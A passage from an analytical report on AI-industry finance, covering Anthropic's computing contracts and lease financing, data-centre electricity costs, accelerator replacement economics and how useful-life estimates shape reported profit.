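| 542–567 | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments plus an estimate for later TPU capacity |
| 671.5 | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts, including maximums |
| up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud computing plus leased chips |
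| 895.4 | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, November 2 amendment |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | The same measure, November 10 amendment |

Even the largest total excludes payments whose amounts are not yet fixed. Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Radar Digital estimates all such payments at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

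Forlini wrongly writes that Anthropic signed its $417 billion of deals on December 31, 2025. Global Data Center Hub's figures from the same prospectus add up to only about $105 billion on that day, so most of the deals must be from 2026.

### How much Anthropic could cancel

Under its firmest commitments, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033. These are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes the difference, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

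The agreements with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs the Colossus sites, are much looser. The May 2026 contract was the first in a series worth up to $120.5 billion, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. But the fixed periods end in January and March 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). After that, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic paid the full rate from December and left at the end of June, it would pay about $22 billion over those seven months, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

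Kahn's $475 billion total for cloud computing includes the SpaceXAI deals at their maximum. Kahn attributes $389.9 billion of it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which equals the three minimums in the first prospectus plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. The total therefore includes a great deal of money that Anthropic can decide not to spend, so it should not be read as a minimum.

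The amount Anthropic cannot cancel depends on how strictly an analyst defines it. The minimum payments in the three cloud contracts total $276.2 billion. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic identifies $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in contracts as subject to termination rights it could exercise or to conditions suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing financing, a site or a permit. About $682 billion is subject to neither. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so Anthropic has little room to cut its spending in the coming year.

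### What Anthropic Direct changes

Under a cloud contract, one supplier provides the chips, the building, the power and the staff for a single price. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that partners, including the data-centre company Fluidstack, build and run for it. The first opened in 2026. Anthropic describes the aim in the prospectus as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments".

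Anthropic already runs its models on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so it can commit to a building first and choose whichever chips are the best value when the building is finished. But Anthropic also takes on obligations of very different lengths. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, its leases for Broadcom equipment run for five years, while its lease from the data-centre developer TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky runs for 20. Some of its power contracts last equally long. Anthropic therefore takes on a risk that a cloud company would normally bear, which is that a building outlasts the demand for the chips inside it.

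Anthropic Direct could also change Anthropic's reported profit even if the cost of running its models stayed the same. Forlini reports that rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. If these were operating leases, the rent would reduce EBITDA, operating income and free cash flow, much as cloud bills do now. If they were finance leases, EBITDA would be about $25 billion a year higher, and free cash flow would exclude the repayments. An analyst comparing Anthropic's 2026 and 2028 margins will have to check how much of its computing has moved from cloud contracts to finance leases.

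Anthropic expects capital expenditure and leases to make up a growing part of its infrastructure spending. Its free cash flow has so far been a fairly complete measure of what it pays for computing, because it has mostly bought services. Each finance lease it adds will make that measure less complete.

### Paying the rent with Broadcom's notes

Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it the money for the lease fees. Under a contract effective from March 31, 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can cover the quarterly fees by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. Anthropic can't draw the money in cash or spend it on anything else. The terms come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

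The notes carry interest of 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of $1.56 billion at 9 percent, or $1.90 billion at 13 percent.

If Anthropic pays rent by issuing notes, the rent still counts as a cost, but no cash leaves the company when the rent is due. When Anthropic later repays the notes, the principal would ordinarily count as financing. Even rent under an operating lease could then be left out of free cash flow, apart from the interest on the notes. Investors would have to look for the rent in the growth of Anthropic's debt.

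So far the notes look more like a backup than a main source of money. Anthropic arranged them before it sold shares to investors in May and June, and a company with so much cash has little reason to borrow at 9 percent. Anthropic would be most likely to use the notes if its revenue fell short of expectations, which is also when Broadcom would least want to lend. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of potential conflicts of interest in the arrangement.

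Google and Amazon are also both suppliers and investors. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon bought $5 billion and may add up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Some of the cash they invest may therefore return to them as rent, which they record as revenue.

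### Companies that exist to own the chips

Much of the equipment Anthropic leases belongs to special purpose vehicles, which are companies that investors set up only to hold it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one, AI XPV Platform, for which investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion of debt. It uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The vehicle keeps the chips, the lease and the loans separate from the other companies' businesses.

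The lenders hold three classes of debt.

| Class | Amount ($ billion) | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers their losses up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay $18 billion and the B lenders would lose everything.

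Broadcom's guarantee saves at most $0.66 billion a year in interest on the A2 debt, the difference between 8.5 percent and 5.75 percent on $24 billion. The true saving is smaller because A2 lenders are repaid before B lenders and so would accept a lower rate even without the guarantee. Broadcom also has reason to give the guarantee because it sells more chips by doing so.

The capital expenditure appears in the vehicle's accounts. Anthropic records its lease as the chips arrive, and Broadcom initially records only an estimate of what its guarantee may cost. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor blog post written before the public filing, repeats reports that the parties meant to keep the deal off the balance sheet. That can be true of the vehicle's loans, but not of Anthropic's lease once it begins, because a lease of this length creates a recorded liability whether it is an operating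 or a finance lease.

A much larger vehicle followed in October 2026. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will lease, with deliveries expected to start in 2027. Broadcom is again supporting the resale value, up to the amount of the loans that must be repaid first. Together, the two vehicles could buy about 200 times as much equipment as Anthropic bought through its own capital expenditure in the first half of the year.

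Investors finance the buildings in a similar way. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic have raised about $15.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google protects lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one project, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75 percent interest despite Google's support, which suggests that lenders still see a serious risk of delays or missed rent.

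### Meta's version and OpenAI's commitments

Meta also used a vehicle for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. The partners planned to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta would rent the whole campus under four-year operating leases with options to extend.

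Without the venture, all of that $27 billion, which does not cover accelerators, would have counted as Meta's capital expenditure. Instead, Meta records rent once the buildings open, and it has to count only four years of rent as lease debt unless it is reasonably certain to stay longer. Investors would be unlikely to finance buildings that last for decades on the basis of a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, it has to pay compensation up to a cap. Meta thus supports Hyperion with its own credit, unlike Anthropic, whose projects have credit support from Broadcom and Google.

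OpenAI has promised to spend more than Anthropic, according to AIStockWire's count, the only measure that covers both. The count includes $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, of which about $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion is with Microsoft, already OpenAI's main supplier in 2025. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with the two developers together. If Anthropic's share is its minimum commitment of about $110 billion, OpenAI's is about $138 billion.

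The commitments AIStockWire lists for OpenAI are about 18 times the company's annualized July revenue, and those it lists for Anthropic are about 10 times that company's annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's burden may be lighter than its ratio suggests, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms and some of the sums may be maximums. AIStockWire marks none of OpenAI's contracts as non-cancelable, but that is because there is no public filing, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI could cancel them.

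### Cheap capacity or debt under another name

Anthropic's defenders see the commitments as the price of securing scarce computing power. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs before. Underestimating them led to the expensive short-term rentals of the third quarter. Epoch AI adds that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. A supplier backs most of that debt, so it is better evidence of confidence in Broadcom and Google than in Anthropic. But investors lent $4.5 billion for chips without such backing.

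EconoTimes reports that Amodei also told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its commitments on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could pay even if demand fell short. Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then, and it has not published the forecast behind them. A 10th-percentile forecast made after a year of exceptional growth could still be far too high.

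Kahn emphasises that Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts to pay about $10.8 billion in the future, or 15 cents for each dollar that Anthropic must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027. Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign fixed multi-year contracts, which would narrow the gap but lower its prices.

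The minimum cloud payments are the closest to debt. If Anthropic paid them evenly over each contract, their present value would be about $180 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, well above its cash and short-term investments. Unlike a borrower, which has already received what it must pay for, Anthropic will get computing power in return for each payment, so the commitment is a net cost only if that capacity is worth less than its price.

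A developer that has committed to renting computing power overpays if the market price falls below the contract price. In the example, suppose that after two years a new customer could rent equivalent capacity for 40 percent less than the developer's $2.64 billion a year. The developer would overpay by $1.06 billion in each of the three remaining years, or about $3.2 billion in total. It would lose this much by having signed early, even if it still had customers for every machine. If it had no customers and couldn't re-rent the capacity, it would lose the full $7.9 billion it still owed.

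Anthropic's revenue must grow substantially to meet its computing commitments. Payments will average $116 billion a year from late 2027, and its other expenses, excluding stock pay and donations, are about $18 billion a year. To cover both, it would need about $135 billion in annual revenue, twice the third-quarter pace. Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and two more quarters of growth at that rate would be enough. The commitments are therefore a reasonable bet while Anthropic is growing this quickly, but they would be ruinous if growth stopped.

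### Who pays if demand falls

A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic first, because its customers can leave sooner than it can get out of its computing contracts. If its revenue stayed at about $68 billion a year, then on the payment schedule above it would fall short by about $20 billion in the first year and $67 billion in each of the next two. The cash and investments it held in September would run out during the third year, though the money it raised by going public in November would delay this. Leaving the SpaceXAI agreements would save it up to $37 billion a year, to the extent that the schedule includes those payments. Some of the conditional contracts would probably lapse too, since suppliers would struggle to finance new data centres in a weak market.

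Some suppliers are far more exposed to Anthropic than others. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contracts equal 1.5 percent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 percent at Microsoft and 4.1 percent at Alphabet, but 39 percent at both Broadcom and the network company Akamai, and 63 percent at SpaceX. At Nscale, a young data-centre company, they equal about 23 times revenue.

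SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic, its main customer, and has little protection if Anthropic leaves. It has already bought the accelerators, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on three months' notice. If Anthropic did so in a downturn, SpaceX would still have the depreciation and the electricity contracts, and would have to find new tenants or use the machines for Grok. In a shortage, though, SpaceX could use the same clause to take the capacity back or demand a higher price.

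Google, Amazon and Microsoft could insist that Anthropic make its minimum payments for as long as it had the money. If Anthropic ran out, they would still own the machines, which they could use themselves or rent to others, probably for less. Google might also have to pay rent on data centres that Fluidstack could no longer afford.

Broadcom would sell fewer chips, and at the same time it might have to accept notes instead of rent and lenders could call on its guarantees. Many companies would be trying to sell used accelerators by then, so the chips would probably sell for little and Broadcom would have to cover more of the loss.

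Amazon has more at risk in its stake in Anthropic than in the contract. It valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. A fall in demand could reduce the value of that stake by more than Amazon would lose if the whole contract disappeared, even if Anthropic could still pay every bill.

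## Why electricity costs are tied to the equipment

Electricity costs little compared with the machines that use it. An accelerator that draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours if it runs all year. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,230. If the accelerator costs $50,000 installed and lasts five years, its depreciation is $10,000 a year, about eight times the cost of its electricity.

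The newest accelerators cost more and draw more power. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated that an Nvidia Rubin GPU costs about $55,000. A rack of 72, with its memory and networking, costs $7.52 million and draws 220 kilowatts, according to 财联社. A data centre with one gigawatt of power holds about 3,557 of these racks and costs $39.5 billion, including land, buildings and power equipment. That is about $154,000 and 3.9 kilowatts per GPU, so the chip accounts for a little over a third of the cost.

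| Per accelerator | Round numbers | Rubin, from Bernstein's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cost | $50,000 | $154,000 |
| Power, including cooling | 2 kW | 3.9 kW |
| Yearly electricity at 7 cents | $1,230 | $2,390 |
| Yearly electricity at 15 cents | $2,630 | $5,130 |
| Yearly depreciation over five years | $10,000 | $30,800 |

The Rubin column overstates depreciation somewhat because Bernstein spreads the whole $39.5 billion over six years, even though buildings last longer than chips and land does not depreciate. Bernstein compares the resulting $6.6 billion a year with an annual electricity bill of $1.3 billion at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a price it considers relatively high. On those figures, electricity is about a sixth of the two costs combined. At 7 cents, it would be less than a tenth.

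Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, has given a higher estimate. Its chairman, Young Liu, put depreciation at six times a $1.3 billion power bill, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (2026). His estimate is probably not independent evidence, because Bernstein had published nearly identical figures earlier in June, down to the number of racks, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Bernstein has since cut its estimate of the price of a rack by 17 percent, mainly because it now assumes cheaper memory and less storage.

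Estimates of cost per gigawatt also differ in which power they count. Epoch AI gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use part of the supply. Bernstein counts total facility power, so its $39.5 billion estimate is comparable to Epoch AI's $30 billion figure.

In a separate model of a data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment, Epoch AI estimates the total yearly cost at $8.5 billion, including a return on the money invested. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent. The electricity bill would then be about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total. If the computing equipment lasted three years instead of seven, the yearly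 cost would rise from $7 billion to $13 billion, an increase of about ten times the electricity bill.

### Electricity inside the price of compute

A developer's accounts do not show how much of its rent pays for electricity. Applying Epoch AI's electricity share of 7 percent and Bernstein's of about 16 percent to Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill gives a range of $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion. If electricity prices rose by half and suppliers passed on the full increase, Anthropic's costs would rise by 2 to 5 percent of its revenue. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier would bear the increase until renewal.

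The price of rented computing power can also include the cost of a power station. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from Nscale at a campus in West Virginia. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*, planning documents put the cost of the full campus and its on-site power plant at about $71 billion, of which $47 billion is for chips. Nscale has to recover the cost of the plant, the fuel and the chips from what its customers pay for compute. To separate energy from the rest of Anthropic's bill, an analyst would have to estimate all three.

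### Power equipment as capital expenditure

Companies that own their data centres have a separate electricity bill, but it leaves out much of what they spend on power. Bernstein estimates that each gigawatt needs $3.2 billion of electrical equipment and $1.8 billion of cooling. Spread over 15 years, that $5 billion adds about $0.33 billion a year to depreciation. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $0.61 billion a year, so about a third of the yearly cost of powering and cooling the site would appear as depreciation, which EBITDA excludes.

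How a developer accounts for a substation also depends on who owns it. A developer that builds its own capitalises the cost. If the utility builds it and recovers the money through its charges, the developer records an operating expense. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through increases in its recurring charges. It would therefore pay for new transmission lines and substations without reporting any capital expenditure on them.

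Buying generators moves spending the other way, from operating expense to capital expenditure. Hong reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic is buying 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators for about $3.4 billion. Anthropic took over orders that the equipment supplier OnePWR Solutions had placed with Caterpillar, and the generators should become available within two years. OnePWR's financial adviser has confirmed a $3.4 billion sale but not the buyer's name. If Anthropic keeps the generators on its own books, the purchase will add capital expenditure equal to seven times its total for the first half of 2026.

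At that price, generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt. Suppose two owners each run a one-gigawatt site, and electricity costs each of them $613 million a year, including any depreciation. One buys it from the grid and records the whole sum as an operating expense. The other owns generators that last 20 years, so it records $100 million of depreciation and $513 million of fuel and upkeep. Operating income is the same for both, but the second owner's EBITDA is $100 million higher. Its free cash flow is $1.9 billion lower in the year it buys the generators.

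Generators can be worth buying even if their electricity costs more than the grid's, because accelerators lose value while they sit unused before a grid connection. The racks in a one-gigawatt Rubin site cost $26.8 billion. If they stay competitive for five years, a six-month delay wastes about $2.7 billion of their value, more than the generators would cost. Reported profit is not reduced by this loss at first, because depreciation has not yet started.

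Anthropic warns in its prospectus that transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain, which is one reason it commits to buildings before chips. Securing a gigawatt of power also largely determines how much a developer will have to spend on equipment. Bernstein's estimates for five accelerator designs all fall between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion per gigawatt. Google's TPU system costs less than 40 percent as much as a Rubin rack, but it draws much less power, so a one-gigawatt site can hold almost three times as many.

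### Power contracts that outlast the chips

Some of Anthropic's contracts for dedicated power and data centres have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Global Data Center Hub, citing the prospectus, reports that the contracts include take-or-pay payments for computing and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power purchase contract held by an American company that rents out data-centre space. If that company fails to pay for its electricity, Anthropic may have to pay instead.

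Its leases for Broadcom's chips last only five years. Suppose a developer signs a 20-year power contract that costs $100 million in the first year and 2.5 percent more each year after that. The payments total about $2.55 billion and have a present value of about $1.01 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. When the first five-year chip lease ends, the developer has paid $526 million for power. The remaining power payments have a present value of $0.99 billion, almost the same as at the start, because the largest payments are now closer.

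The remaining payments on an ordinary contract to buy electricity resemble debt, but they do not appear on the developer's balance sheet because the contract is a purchase commitment. If the developer controls a particular power plant, the contract may count as a lease, and the fixed payments then become lease debt. That debt excludes fuel charges that vary with use, even when the developer bears all the risk of higher prices.

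When fuel costs are uncapped, an interruption to the gas supply is probably a greater danger than a rise in the price. If fuel cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1.7 gigawatts of generators all year would use about $450 million of gas. If the price doubled, the extra $450 million would be a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized compute bill in the third quarter. If the gas supply stopped, the data centre, which costs about 20 times as much as the generators, would earn nothing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned of pipeline bottlenecks in its November 2 filing. Anthropic did not connect the fuel terms to the OnePWR generators.

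Global Data Center Hub argues that lenders will finance a new gas plant only if a customer promises to pay for decades. It adds that chips can serve as security for a chip lease, while a gas plant built for one customer offers lenders no such security. That may be too pessimistic while power is scarce, since another developer might take over a site with a working supply. But if demand for AI fell, many such sites could come on the market at the same time.

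The long contracts also depend on demand for computing growing faster than chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy efficient each year. At that rate, a given amount of electricity supports 5.4 times as much computing after five years, so a developer that replaced all its chips would need 5.4 times as much work to use the power it had already bought. Epoch AI finds that demand has so far grown faster than efficiency. The contracts therefore look reasonable on past trends, but those trends may not hold for 20 years.

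### Replacing accelerators when power is scarce

A site with a fixed power supply can add new accelerators only by switching off old ones. An old accelerator may still earn more than its electricity costs, but it uses power that would let a newer one do more work.

Nvidia's Rubin racks improve on the previous generation, Blackwell, by less per kilowatt than per rack. Bernstein puts a Rubin rack at 3.5 times the computing power of a Blackwell rack, but the Rubin rack also draws more electricity. Bernstein's cost estimates imply that a gigawatt would supply roughly 5,800 Blackwell racks, if the rest of the site cost the same. On that basis, switching to Rubin would give a little over twice as much computing from the same power.

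Suppose a site has a four-year-old accelerator that draws 2 kilowatts and brings in $5,000 a year. A new one draws the same power but does four times as much work, so it brings in $20,000 a year. That improvement is roughly what Epoch AI's efficiency trend implies over four years. The new accelerator costs $50,000 to buy and install, or about $13,190 a year if that price is recovered over five years at 10 percent interest.

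| $ per year | Old accelerator | New accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Electricity at 7 cents | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| Cost of buying the machine | 0 | 13,190 |
| Left over | 3,770 | 5,580 |

The purchase price of the old accelerator should not affect the decision to replace it, because the owner cannot recover that money by keeping the machine. Replacing it gains the owner $1,810 a year, even though the old machine's revenue is about four times its electricity bill. The price of electricity does not change this gain, because both machines use the same amount. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would have $1,400 less left over each year with either machine, so the gain would still be $1,810.

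Whether replacement pays depends on the price of computing. If that price fell by a quarter, the old accelerator would bring in $3,750 a year and the new one $15,000. After electricity and the cost of the purchase, the new machine would leave $580, compared with $2,520 for the old one, so the owner should keep the old one. Replacement pays here only if the old accelerator can bring in more than about $4,400 a year. A power shortage makes replacement more likely to pay because it prevents rivals from adding capacity that would push prices down.

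At a site with spare power and room for more machines, the owner would install the new accelerator and keep the old one. Together they would leave the owner $9,350 a year. The old machine would be worth running until its revenue fell to about $1,230 plus its maintenance costs. The same accelerator can therefore have a longer working life at one site than at another, even if its owner uses the same depreciation schedule for both.

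Spare grid power gives an owner little reason to keep an old accelerator if adding the new one means building more space. At Bernstein's figure of $12.7 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings, power equipment and cooling, space for a 2-kilowatt accelerator costs about $25,400. At the annual facilities charge of about 13 percent in Epoch AI's model, that comes to $3,300 a year. Building the space and keeping the old accelerator would then be only $470 a year better than replacing it. Generators at the price of the OnePWR deal would add about $520 a year, which would cancel the advantage.

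Older sites may also need work before they can house new racks. Bernstein estimates that cooling equipment costs about $102,000 for a Rubin rack, twice as much as for a Blackwell rack. If replacing an old accelerator gains the owner $1,810 a year for five years, that gain is worth about $6,900 today at 10 percent interest. The owner should keep the old accelerator if refitting its slot for a new one would cost more than that.

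Replacement is more attractive if the owner can sell the old machine or move it to a site with spare power. If the owner scraps it instead, they must immediately deduct the undepreciated part of its price from profit. After four years, the deduction would be $10,000 on a five-year depreciation schedule and about $16,700 on a six-year one.

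## How many years an AI accelerator stays useful

The useful life a company assumes for its accelerators affects its reported profit from the day it switches them on. In the example of the $10 billion cluster, the supplier has $2.6 billion a year left after paying for power and upkeep. It reports a healthy profit if it expects the machines to last six years, and a heavy loss if it expects three.

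| Useful life | Yearly depreciation ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 1.67 | 0.93 | 31% |
| Five years | 2.00 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Four years | 2.50 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Three years | 3.33 | −0.73 | −24% |

The supplier breaks even if it can rent out the machines for about 3.8 years. A wrong estimate of their useful life changes when it reports a profit or loss, but not the total. Suppose it assumes six years, but nobody will rent the machines after three. It reports operating income of $0.93 billion to investors in each of the first three years, then has to deduct the remaining $5 billion of the purchase price at once. Its total loss is $2.2 billion, the same as on a three-year schedule.

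### The lives that companies use

Companies do not publish a separate useful life for accelerators. In *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026), Sean checked the latest annual reports of five large buyers and found that they include accelerators in broader categories such as servers and network equipment. The table combines Sean's findings with the company announcements that Parker collected in *The Useful Life Question*. Oracle's change and Meta's earlier figure come from The Economist, quoted in *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025).

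| Company | Took effect | Change in server life | Stated effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 to 6 years | $3.7 billion more operating income expected in the first year |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 years | $3.9 billion less depreciation and $3.0 billion more net income in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | 5 to 6 years | $20 million less expense in 2023 |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | about $0.9 billion more operating income expected in the first quarter |
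| Oracle | 2024 | 5 to 6 years | – |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5 years for some equipment | $1.4 billion more depreciation and $1.0 billion less net income in 2025 |
| Meta | January 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years for most equipment | $2.9 billion less depreciation and $2.6 billion more net income in 2025 |

The latest annual reports of Alphabet, for 2025, and Microsoft, for the year to June 2026, mention no further change for servers.

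CoreWeave's change had little effect in 2023 because the company was still small, but it matters much more now. Depreciation and amortisation came to $1,393 million in the second quarter of 2026. Going back to five years would raise that charge by up to a fifth, or about $280 million, which is more than the company's operating income of $207 million in the third quarter.

Amazon is the only company in the table that has shortened an estimate of server life. It blamed the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. It also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon first expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, but the extra depreciation reached $889 million in nine months and $1.4 billion over the full year. The cost probably grew because Amazon kept buying equipment the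 change covers.

Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day Amazon shortened its own. Parker, who runs the investment firm Buxton Helmsley, argues that the two companies own substantially similar hardware, so the difference reflects managers' freedom to stretch an estimate more than it reflects economics. National Law Review gives a more innocent explanation. Accounting rules base the estimate on how long each company expects to use its own assets, and workloads, cooling and building design differ between companies. Amazon's customers can ask for the newest chips, while Meta can move old chips to less demanding jobs internally. These differences could justify a gap of half a year, but investors cannot check whether they do.

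Amazon's decision is better evidence about accelerators than any of the extensions, because it did not raise Amazon's reported profit. It supports a five-year life for part of the fleet, still much longer than the two or three years that the strongest critics propose.

### Microsoft's longer life for buildings

The main new change in 2026 concerns buildings. In July, at the start of its financial year, Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing "our operating history and expected use of these assets", according to CFO Dive. This would cut annual depreciation on $10 billion of buildings from $667 million to $400 million. But Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in the first year.

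The investor newsletter post *Microsoft: Cloud and AI revenue accelerating* reports that Hood expected a larger effect on capital expenditure. Microsoft counts finance leases as capital expenditure but not operating leases. A building lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the building's useful life. That threshold is 11.25 years for a building with a 15-year life. If the life is extended to 25 years, the threshold rises to 18.75 years, so a 15-year lease becomes an operating lease.

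Microsoft can therefore rent the same building for the same money and report less capital expenditure. Fortune (2026) called Microsoft's capital expenditure forecast of more than $50 billion for the September quarter an understatement for this reason. The change could affect much of Microsoft's future spending, because on June 30 the company had signed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. It may also help explain why Microsoft's own measure of capital expenditure grew so much more slowly than its cash spending in that quarter.

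A 25-year life is a bold assumption for an AI data centre. The blogger dshr had already called a 15-year life "laughable", arguing that data centres now being built probably cannot house the next major generation of Nvidia racks. The objection applies more to cooling and power equipment than to walls and grid connections, which an owner can keep when it refits the inside. But an owner that has to refit several times will spend much more in total than the building's original price.

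### How a change of estimate reaches profit

US accounting rules treat a new useful life as a change in estimate. The company spreads the asset's remaining book value over its remaining years and does not restate its earlier accounts. It must disclose the effect on current profit, but it does not have to show how the new life would have changed profit in earlier years.

Suppose the supplier has depreciated its $10 billion cluster for two years on a five-year schedule, leaving a book value of $6 billion. It then decides that the machines will last six years in all, so it spreads the $6 billion over the remaining four years at $1.5 billion a year. Annual operating income rises from $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion. If the supplier had assumed six years from the start, it would report only $0.93 billion. Extending the schedule partway through raises income in the later years by more, because a larger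 share of the cost was already charged to the earlier years.

If the supplier instead decides after two years that the machines will last only four, it has to record $3 billion of depreciation in each of the remaining two years, resulting in an annual operating loss of $0.4 billion.

Burry, the investor who estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion, has called extending asset lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to National Law Review, however, an extension is neither fraud nor the correction of an error if the company can support its new estimate with evidence. Auditors must also check that the estimate is reasonable. Companies still have considerable freedom, since auditors accepted both Amazon's change and Meta's.

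### When a company has to write an asset down

A company does not have to record a loss just because its accelerators have fallen in value. Under the American test that Rajgopal describes, the company compares the equipment's book value with the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of it, without discounting cash that will arrive later. The company writes the equipment down to fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay, only if the total expected cash is below the book value.

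After two years on the five-year schedule, the supplier's cluster has a book value of $6 billion. If the rent falls to $2.5 billion a year, the supplier keeps $2.1 billion a year after power and upkeep, or $6.3 billion over the remaining three years. That is more than the book value, so the supplier passes the test and records no loss, even though the income is worth only $5.2 billion today at 10 percent interest. If the rent falls to $2 billion a year, the expected cash is $4.8 billion, so the supplier fails the test and writes the cluster down to about $4 billion.

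International rules discount the expected cash, so a company following them would probably record a loss at the higher rent too.

Assuming a longer useful life raises profit each year and also makes a write-down less likely, so if that assumption is too optimistic, the correction comes later. On the five-year schedule, the supplier fails the test and records a loss if the rent falls by more than 20 percent. On a six-year schedule, the book value after two years is higher, at $6.7 billion, but the supplier can count an extra year of expected income, so the rent would have to fall by more than 31 percent.

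### Burry's claim of $176 billion

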